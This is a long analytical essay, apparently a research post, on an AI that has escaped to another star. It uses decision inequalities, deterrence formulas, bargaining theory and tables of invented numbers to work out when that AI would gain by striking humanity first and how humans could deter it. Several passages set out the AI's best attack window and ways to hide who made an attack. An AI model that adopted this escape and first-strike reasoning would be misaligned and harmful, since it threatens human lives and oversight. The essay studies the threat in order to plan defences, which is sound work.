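The AI could also use the energy to settle other stars. If a 30-gram self-replicating probe is possible, the energy in one standard projectile could launch about 400,000 of them at 0.5c, with fuel to stop. Settling those stars quickly would leave fewer for humans without a fight. An AI in a race for territory might therefore do better to send probes before projectiles, although it could soon have enough energy for both.

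An attack would also show that the AI was alive, when humans might have assumed that it had died on the way, and the projectile's path would point back to the star it came from. *Colder Wars*, an essay on first strikes in space, describes a way to avoid blame. On the Earth, satellites track missiles from launch, and the isotopes in fallout reveal who made a bomb. But if someone quietly pushes a comet out of the Kuiper belt, the victims learn only that it came from their own system. An attacker could also take a comet from one system and throw it at another, so that the victims retaliate against the wrong neighbour. These methods would do little to hide an escaped AI if humans knew of exactly one escape. They would work better if several AIs had escaped or if a hostile government might have been responsible.

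The best-known argument against an attack comes from Millidge. He writes that a pure paperclip maximiser would be unlikely to invade its neighbours once the galaxies have owners, because it would spend far more energy on the war than it gained. It would end up with fewer paperclips than if it had converted its own galaxy and "then sat there for the rest of time".

This argument is about conquering a mature galaxy that is already settled. It assumes that defenders are prepared and can stop attacks with few resources, and that the attacker wants their matter. Humans live on one planet and have almost no defences in space. An AI that wanted to remove a rival would not need the Earth's matter, and nearly every star in the galaxy would still be free. Millidge makes an exception for this kind of case, because an attacker could destroy a young, inexperienced civilisation with far fewer resources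 than a mature one. He also expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, when two colonisers reach it at about the same time and fight over it. Humanity and a recently escaped AI would be in much the same position.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose the AI measures everything as a share of the future resources it could win or lose. It gains by attacking if

p × s > c + q × L,

where

- p is the chance that the attack stops humans from expanding,
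- s is the share of future resources that humans would otherwise take,
- c is the cost of the attack,
- q is the rise in the chance of a human strike on the AI that the attack causes,
- L is the share of its own future that the AI would lose in that strike.

q can also account for the AI's fear of a human attack. If the AI thinks that humans will strike anyway, and that attacking first makes this less likely, q is negative and becomes a reason to attack.

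The table uses invented numbers for two cases, since nobody has estimated these quantities for an escaped AI. In the one-planet case, humans have not left the solar system and the AI has settled ten systems. In the settled case, humans have colonies at twenty stars and the AI still has only one base.

| | One-planet case | Settled case |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the attack stops human expansion | 0.5 | 0.05 |
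| s, share humans would otherwise take | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain, p × s | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| c, cost of the attack | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| q, added chance of a human strike | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| L, share of the AI's future lost | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected loss, c + q × L | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Does attacking pay? | Yes | No |

In the one-planet case, attacking would still be worthwhile if its chance of success fell to about one in ten. It would stop being worthwhile if the AI had only one base, because the expected loss would rise to 0.2. The AI's best time to attack is therefore after it has spread to several stars and before humans have. That period will occur only if the AI spreads first.

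The inequality treats every star as equally valuable, as a paperclip maximiser would. An AI that cared much more about its first star than its thousandth would weigh losses more heavily than gains and be more cautious. If its goal needed only one star, s would hardly matter, and fear would be its only remaining reason to attack.

### Korhonen's case for deterrence

Korhonen's paper is about the expected loss, q × L. He starts from an argument that American strategists made in the early Cold War. They reasoned that if war had some chance of breaking out every year, it would come eventually, so it was better to fight before weapons became more destructive. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The government did not adopt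 the idea. Opponents had moral and political objections, and a surprise attack could not reliably destroy every Soviet weapon.

Korhonen thinks the last objection is stronger for attacks between stars. He assumes that no attack or defence is certain to succeed completely. An attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying its victim's ability to hit back, while the victim only has to be able to do unacceptable damage in return. The attacker also faces four difficulties.

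1. **Stale intelligence.** The attacker has to find every important settlement from an outdated picture, and the victim may have new technology or colonies elsewhere by the time the weapons arrive. Retaliation needs less information, because it only has to hurt.
2. **Survivors.** An attack proves to any survivors that a dangerous enemy exists. The two sides could hardly negotiate a peace or check that the other was keeping it, so only extermination would make the attacker safe. It could leave automated sentinels to hunt survivors, but this would make the attack costlier and less certain.
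3. **Witnesses.** Anyone else who notices the attack learns that the attacker is willing to exterminate its neighbours, and may decide to strike it first. These witnesses are most likely to be relatives of one side or the other, such as colonies.
4. **Inexperience.** To become good at judging alien opponents, a civilisation would have to fight several of them and survive. Almost any attacker would therefore be making its first attempt.

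Korhonen combines these difficulties in a formula. The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party ready to strike it. The chance of punishment is

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party).

If the attacker is 95% certain of each of the four conditions, the risk that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90% certainty, the risk is about 34%. To bring it below 1%, the attacker would need to be about 99.75% certain of each condition.

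Korhonen looks at nuclear strategy to judge whether 18.5% is enough to deter an attack. One study of American and Russian forces treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent. The ten largest American cities have about 24.5 million people, or 7.9% of the population. Other strategists have suggested a million deaths would be enough. He concludes that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of everything the attacker has is credible. Since a single fast probe could endanger a whole planet, he expects a risk approaching 20% to make an attacker at least cautious.

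The formula probably overstates the risk. It multiplies the four probabilities as if they were independent, but out-of-date information could make several conditions fail at once. If all four always failed together, the chance of punishment would be only 5%. The formula also treats every failure as certain to bring retaliation, although Korhonen admits that survivors might be unable to strike back or afraid of being noticed. It also leaves out the danger of doing nothing. An attacker that already expects a 20% chance of a strike from its neighbour loses little by accepting an 18.5% chance of retaliation.

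### How an escaped AI differs from Korhonen's aliens

Copies in other systems make the largest difference. An AI with a single base and an 18.5% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of 18.5%, well above Korhonen's range. If the AI has equal bases in ten systems and humans can destroy one of them, the expected loss is about 1.9%, near the bottom of the range. With a hundred systems it is about 0.2%, and the threat hardly matters. Korhonen warns that the idea of unacceptable damage might not apply to aliens at all. It also applies poorly to an AI that can store itself in many places.

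But copies that live light-years apart might not remain one agent. Korhonen expects colonies to make their own decisions about war, and he thinks an aggressive civilisation may have most to fear from its own species, which it threatens and could expose to retaliation. If one copy of an AI attacked the Earth, the other copies would run the same risk, so they might restrain it or attack it afterwards. They would have reason to do so only if their goals had drifted apart, or if they cared more about their own survival than about the goal they share.

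The AI would also know more about its victim than an alien would, but the most important parts of that knowledge would go out of date fastest, because humans who knew about the escape would have a special reason to build interceptors, habitats and better AI of their own. The AI would have less reason to worry about witnesses, since nobody knows of any aliens nearby and humanity may have no colonies at other stars. If it were certain of its targets and of the absence of third parties, and 95% sure of each of the other two conditions, the chance of punishment would still be about 10%.

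That figure depends on humans being able to retaliate, which they can't do at present. Korhonen compares humanity to the Soviet Union before its first atomic bomb in 1949, exposed to attack but closer every year to being able to retaliate. Humans would have to build a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, before the AI was ready. *Colder Wars* describes two designs. A fleet could wait silently in deep space, listening for a regular broadcast from home, and attack if the broadcast stopped. Or a civilisation could keep launching heavy objects towards its rival on courses that would just miss, and steer them to hit if it was attacked.

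A fleet kept for retaliation would have two advantages over nuclear missiles. According to Korhonen, flights that last decades remove the need to keep weapons on alert, which reduces the risk of an accidental launch. The side that retaliates would also suffer no fallout or nuclear winter, so its threat would be more credible. But if the AI had a hundred bases, humans would need the location of every base to target them all, and they would not know most of them. The fleet would also have to stay hidden to survive, yet the AI would have to know about it to be deterred, and any proof that it existed might help the AI find it.

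*Colder Wars* doubts that deterrence would work in space and calls pre-emptive strikes "nigh-guaranteed". Attacks can come from any direction, do enormous damage, and may arrive before the defenders can respond. The essay overstates the attacker's advantage when it argues that breaking up an incoming body is useless because the same mass keeps coming. If the defenders break it up early enough, most of the pieces miss. The essay's point about blame is stronger, because a fleet cannot deter an attacker it cannot identify.

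### Why both sides might prefer a deal and still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should prefer a settlement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls it the central puzzle that they sometimes fight anyway. Many explanations only show why fighting might look attractive. He argues that a full explanation must also show what stops the two sides from finding an agreement that both prefer.

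An example shows why such an agreement usually exists. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of winning a war over the nearby stars, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of them by fighting. The AI can then expect 75% from a war and humans 15%, so both do better with any division that gives the AI between 75% and 85%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and also predicts a settlement that divides the stakes roughly in proportion to military strength.

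Fearon finds two main things that can prevent a deal. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, and may gain by lying about them. The other is a commitment problem, in which one side would have a reason to break the agreement later. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing because the sides can usually link issues or pay compensation. Stars are easy to divide, but no share of them would satisfy an AI that wanted humans not to exist.

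Preventive war is a commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising power does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions. Suppose that the Earth's industry is growing faster than the AI's, and that in 50 years the AI's chance of winning a war will have dropped from 80% to 30%. Humans would then give up at most 35% of the stars to avoid a war. They would gladly promise the AI 75% for ever today, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger. The AI can expect 75% if it attacks now and at most 35% if it waits, so it attacks, although both sides would have preferred the deal. In general, a declining side gains from preventive war when its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the fall is 50 percentage points and the combined losses are 10.

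If the AI were growing faster, humans could reason the same way, and an AI that expected this might strike first. Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks share the same basic mechanism. A large, rapid change in power makes both dangerous, and a young industry that doubles every year or two would bring such a change.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems with broadly human abilities. Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems are worse between humans and AIs than between states, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can easily read an AI's reasoning, and sudden gains in ability could upset any agreement. He adds that a commitment problem could also arise because the two sides lack "focal points", obvious limits that each expects the other to respect. Armies can agree to spare cities because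 both sides have them, but he argues that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to make such a deal about.

An AI at another star would have territory, so each side could follow a simple rule of keeping to its own half of the space between them. The rule may also last longer if settled systems are hard to conquer. Humans could then let the AI settle some of the disputed stars first, which would be much more reliable than a promise because humans could not easily take those stars back after growing stronger.

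### Bargaining across light-years

An offer sent to an AI ten light-years away would get no answer for 20 years. If either side's industry doubled every year, terms that were fair when the offer was sent would no longer make sense when the answer arrived. Haggling would be impractical, so each side would probably have to send a complete proposal that allowed for growth.

Negotiating soon after the AI leaves would be much quicker than waiting until it reaches another star. A year after leaving at 0.5c, the AI would be half a light-year away, and a message sent then would get an answer in two years. The AI would have no industry or weapon yet, so humans could offer it safe passage in return for limits on what it builds. But its promises would be least reliable at that stage, because it would be far stronger by the time it had to keep them.

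Verification is therefore the main difficulty. Korhonen thinks that little short of a physical visit could confirm a statement made across interstellar distances. He writes that in the worst case, two civilisations might be unable to ease tensions at all. He intends his argument about deterrence to hold even then.

AI systems might have better ways of making promises than human governments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that limit their own future choices, make those limits verifiable, and communicate them to each other, perhaps with a delay. An agent might hand its decisions to a successor that is bound to follow certain rules. It might also make a few general commitments early and leave the details until it has learned more. The agents could learn of each other's commitments through a channel that both trust, such as a server.

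With the AI at another star, humans would need to know that the program it had shown them was the one running its factories, and that no other copy existed. They could send an inspector, a probe with its own AI that stayed in the system and reported what it saw. Its reports would take ten years to reach the Earth, but they would still be useful. If the AI took five years to build a launcher and the inspector reported the work on the first day, the report would arrive about six years before the first projectile. If the AI destroyed the inspector instead, the reports would stop, which would also warn the Earth.

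A warning from an inspector at the AI's star would give humans time to evacuate cities or launch a retaliatory strike, which might be enough to make the AI keep an agreement. The AI could ask for an inspector in the solar system on the same terms. However, it could still evade inspection by sending a seed to another star and building the launcher there. Humans would need an inspector at every star system the AI might reach, and each would have to arrive before the AI or have its permission to be there. A laser array would also be hard to ban, since the AI might need one to launch probes.

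## Lost territory or lasting threat

If humans knew that an AI had reached another star and had no reliable way to bargain with it, they would need to estimate how bad its escape was for them. Two simple models give different estimates. In the territory model, the AI takes a fixed share of the stars that humans could otherwise have settled and does no further harm. In the threat model, there is also a chance of attack every year for as long as both sides exist.

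### Territory lost for good

The territory model depends on Wiblin's prediction that space will become a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to the civilisation that colonised it first. Conquest would use more resources than it gained, so ownership would depend almost entirely on who settled where during a few million years of rapid colonisation. If the same holds between stars, the loss from an escape depends only on how early the AI starts and how fast it spreads.

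The solar system would also be worth little to an escaped AI. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that an AI in control of the Earth would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month if it kept humans alive. The delay would reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth. But that AI would have full power over the humans it spared. An escaped AI would lose far more to humans who settled other stars.

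Korhonen thinks that civilisations able to travel between stars would have ample room for at least thousands of years, so they would have no need to provoke their neighbours. He adds that trade can benefit both sides even when one is far more advanced.

Wiblin's patchwork is made of whole galaxies, millions of light-years apart. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post apparently also by Stone, considers single stars surrounded by Dyson swarms. It estimates that a defender could hold out with a fifth of its star's output, and perhaps as little as a twentieth, against an attacker using the whole output of an equal star. The defender could move its collectors out of the way, and rebuilding them would probably take less energy than the attack.

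These ratios are the author's opinion, and they support the territory model less than they seem to. At five to one, an AI that had settled five Sun-like stars could match everything the Sun's owners could do, so an AI that gains territory also becomes more dangerous. The post counts an attack as successful only if the attacker takes the system and keeps it, but an AI that only wanted to remove a rival would need much less. The post's author also thinks attackers would have the advantage against human beings, because they could spray radiation over large areas.

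Losing a share of the stars might not be permanent either. Stone points out in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that later, faster craft could overtake an early mission. An AI travelling at 0.01c would need 1,000 years to cover ten light-years, so a human craft at 0.1c could leave up to 900 years later and still arrive first. If the AI flew at 0.1c and the humans at 0.5c, the humans could leave up to 80 years later. A craft that arrived slightly after the AI might still win, since *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that attackers have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years after someone reaches a new star.

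### A risk that adds up

In the threat model, the chance of getting through many years without an attack is the product of the chances for each year. For small yearly risks, this gives

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly risks).

If the yearly risk of an attack stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack within 10,000 years is 63%. If the risk starts at that level but steadily fades, falling to 37% of its value every 1,000 years, the total chance never exceeds about 9.5%, however long both sides exist. That is the same as the chance from 1,000 years at the starting risk.

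The table compares five ways the yearly risk could develop. All start at an average of 1 in 10,000, a number chosen only for illustration.

| How the yearly risk changes | Total after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 9.5% | 63% | certain |
| Fades with a time constant of 1,000 years | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Fades slowly, as 1/(1 + t/1,000 years) | 6.7% | 21% | certain, but only 50% after a million years |
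| Doubles every century | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | certain |
| Unknown: either zero for ever or 2 in 10,000, equally likely | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |

This arithmetic underlies both Stone's warning about a galactic civilisation and the early Cold War argument that war was bound to come, which Korhonen calls mathematically sound. The reasoning is correct if the yearly risk stays above some minimum, or if it fades too slowly, as in the third row. If it fades quickly, the total risk can stay small for ever.

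The last row matters because much of the uncertainty is about what kind of AI has escaped. If there is an even chance that it will never attack, the total risk cannot exceed 50%. Quiet years are then evidence that it never will, and after 10,000 of them the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50% to about 12%. But an AI waiting for a good moment would be just as quiet, and silence before it could have attacked is not evidence.

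Wiblin makes a similar argument from silence about aliens. No other civilisation has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, so he thinks an attack in the next thousand is unlikely. An escaped AI would have no such record, because it would have existed for only a few years when it left.

### What makes the risk fade or grow

Dispersal and good defences both lower the yearly risk by making an attack less likely to work. Settled borders remove one motive for attack, since an AI gains nothing by stopping humans from expanding into stars that already have owners. They also weaken the argument in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which depends on an escaped AI arming itself with unclaimed resources. Once both sides had filled the stars around them, neither could easily outgrow the other.

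In the much longer run, *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts that civilisations will take up star lifting, drawing gas out of a star to use as fuel. People could then live far from any star, and an attacker would have no obvious target.

Other changes raise the risk. The AI's industry grows from nothing until it can launch one projectile, and then thousands. If its copies at different stars could each decide to attack, the yearly risk would also grow with the number of copies.

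The danger could also peak when humans are about to become a serious rival, since a first strike would gain the most then. The temptation to strike depends partly on who else might be watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an agent that has located another and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants only to survive as long as possible, and it can never be sure it knows about every other agent nearby. One it hasn't detected might attack it for striking or help it for holding back.

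In one of Dam's examples, the other agent is a known aggressor that attacks in every step after the first. If no unseen party acts, an agent that strikes can expect to last 2.63 steps out of three, and one that does nothing 1.91. Dam then asks how likely an unseen party's involvement can be before this advantage stops being safe to rely on. The threshold is

w = m/(m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of striking in steps (here 0.72), a is the chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks (here 0.9), and n is the number of steps after the first (here two). This gives about 44%. Below that, striking is better whatever else the agent believes. Above it, the answer depends on what the agent thinks the unseen party would do. With 200 later steps, the threshold falls to about 4%.

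An AI that planned to exist for millions of years could therefore justify a first strike from what it knew about humans alone only if it were almost certain that nobody else would interfere. The unseen party could be alien, a second escaped AI, or a human colony that the first AI had missed. However, Dam proves only that some beliefs above the threshold favour restraint, and an AI might hold other beliefs. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that knows every course except a first strike would lead to its destruction, so humans would be unwise to convince an escaped AI that they were certain to hunt it down.

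### Three periods after an escape

The two models are compatible if they describe different periods. At first, the AI is travelling and building and cannot strike. The dangerous period begins when it can strike and most people still live in known locations, such as planets on predictable orbits. After that, an attack could no longer kill most people, and how the stars are divided matters more than the threat of attack.

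An AI that flies ten light-years at 0.1c and then builds for a century could hit the Earth 211 years after its escape. If humans need 1,000 years to scatter, the dangerous window would last 789 years. Wiblin gives 1,000 years as an outer estimate for having backups on random orbits, so assuming that most people could move by then is optimistic. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack in the window is 7.6%. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions, with all years counted from the escape.

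| Case | Earliest strike | Most people dispersed | Length of the window | Risk during the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | year 211 | year 1,000 | 789 years | 7.6% |
| AI flies at 0.5c and builds for 20 years | year 51 | year 1,000 | 949 years | 9.1% |
| Humans began dispersing 300 years before the escape | year 211 | year 700 | 489 years | 4.8% |
| Humans disperse twice as fast | year 211 | year 500 | 289 years | 2.8% |
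| AI settles 100 light-years away | year 1,211 | year 1,000 | none | 0% |

Each light-year of distance adds about 11 years to the silent interval if the AI flies at 0.1c, and about three if it flies at 0.5c. Humans can choose how soon and how fast they disperse, but not how far away the AI settles. An AI that settled far away could later build a launcher closer to the Earth.

The 7.6% depends heavily on the invented yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000, it would be about 55%. Some danger would also remain after the window. If the yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 then faded with a time constant of 200 years, the total would rise to 9.4%, but the later attacks would kill fewer people.

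The race for territory would be over long before the window closed. In the worked case, the AI could launch its own probes from about year 200. Suppose both sides' expansion waves average 0.05c. By the formula for dividing the stars between two waves, humans would get half of the stars if their wave also started in year 200, a quarter if it started in year 300, and nothing beyond the solar system if it started after year 400. If humans took 1,000 years to leave their planet, they would have lost the other stars 600 years before they were safe.

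If s is the share of stars that the AI takes, R the chance of an attack in the window and k the part of humanity's future that the attack would destroy, humans can expect to keep

(1 − s) × (1 − R × k)

of what they could have had without the escape. With a human wave that starts in year 300, s is 0.75. If an attack would destroy everything, k is 1, and humans keep about 23%. The escape has then cost them 77 percentage points, of which territory accounts for 75 and the risk of attack for two.

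This result depends on measuring the loss in stars. Losing distant stars kills nobody, but a 7.6% chance of an attack that would kill eight billion people amounts to about 600 million expected deaths. The territory model captures nearly all of the loss for someone who cares mainly about how many people could live in the far future, but someone who cares mainly about people alive during the window will worry far more about the attack.

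### Who expects what

Wiblin and Millidge both lean towards the patchwork, but only for mature, prepared civilisations. Neither thinks humanity is one today, so both hold something close to the combined model, with a threat now and a patchwork later.

The LessWrong post on defensive AI predicts a continuing threat but gives no dates. Its argument is strongest while most resources in space are unclaimed, which is also when the AI has had the least time to use them.

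Stone's position is harder to place. In a footnote to the 2025 post, he guesses that star systems may be easier to defend until a civilisation can use all of its star's energy, and that attackers have a large advantage after that. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* reverses this, giving attackers the advantage at a newly reached star and defenders the advantage once a Dyson swarm exists. If the earlier guess is right, the yearly risk grows as both sides mature, as in the table row where it doubles, but if the later view is right, the risk declines.

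A commenter on Stone's earlier post expects no lasting threat, because humanity would almost certainly have built a superintelligence before settling several stars. All mature civilisations would know roughly the same physics, so an outsider would have an advantage only in the region it already held, and local damage could be repaired from backups elsewhere. Stone replied that the first interstellar mission might leave before any superintelligence exists. In the case of an escaped AI, the capable AI is the one that escaped, so the commenter's argument works only if humans also have a trustworthy AI of similar ability.

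Other forum commenters argue mainly that an aligned AI that had already claimed the free resources of the solar system would hold off any misaligned AI that came later, even one that caught up in technology. A lead in space could grow quickly. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that if someone spent $500 million to start building a Dyson swarm, a rival who noticed four years later would need about $40 billion to catch up. One reader objected that such gaps would be rare, because anyone with the technology would know better than to wait.

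If an aligned AI expands first, an escaped AI finds the solar system occupied and has to go elsewhere, but it has the head start at an empty star. Humans might refuse to let any AI build an industry larger than their own, however well it seemed to behave, and the aligned AI would then never gain its lead in the solar system.

### What humans should do first

The priority of five kinds of preparation depends on the model. The rankings below are rough judgements based on the calculations above, with 1 as the most valuable.

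| Measure | Territory model | Threat model | When it matters most in the combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing or delaying the launch | 1 | 1 | Before the escape |
| Industrial growth in space | 2 | 3 | From before the escape to the end of the silent interval |
| Bargaining | 3 | 5 | Early in the silent interval, before the AI has a weapon |
| Dispersing people | 4 | 2 | Before the earliest possible strike |
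| Watching the sky | 5 | 4 | From the escape to the end of the window |

Preventing the launch is the top priority in both models because it removes the whole loss. Delaying it also helps. In the worked case, where the human wave starts in year 300, a ten-year delay would give humans another 2.5% of the stars. It would lower the risk of an attack by only about 0.1 percentage points, but that would still mean about seven million fewer expected deaths.

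Industrial growth matters in the territory model mainly because it lets humans send out their own probes sooner. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* compares an actor that sets off for Alpha Centauri with one that stays and builds a swarm around the Sun. It predicts that the one that stays will win, because it could disrupt the laser pushing the other's craft and would soon have the energy to send probes to thousands of stars. An AI that left early with few resources would be weaker if humans used the Sun's energy. In the threat model, the same industry would supply interceptors and new habitats.

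Spreading people out does little to increase our share of the stars, since machines can claim stars for humanity, but it is the most direct way to shorten the period of danger.

Bargaining ranks last in the threat model because neither side could easily check the other's promises. A deal that held would be much more useful. For example, if it halved a constant yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk over 10,000 years would fall from 63% to 39%. A deal needs less trust in the territory model, because each side could see which stars the other had settled and could hold its own by occupying them.

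Telescopes would be nearly useless if only territory were at stake. If an attack were possible, a few hours' warning from them would help only people who already had interceptors or shelters. Telescopes could be more useful during the silent interval before an attack, when the heat of the AI's industry would show how fast it was growing, and so roughly when it could attack.
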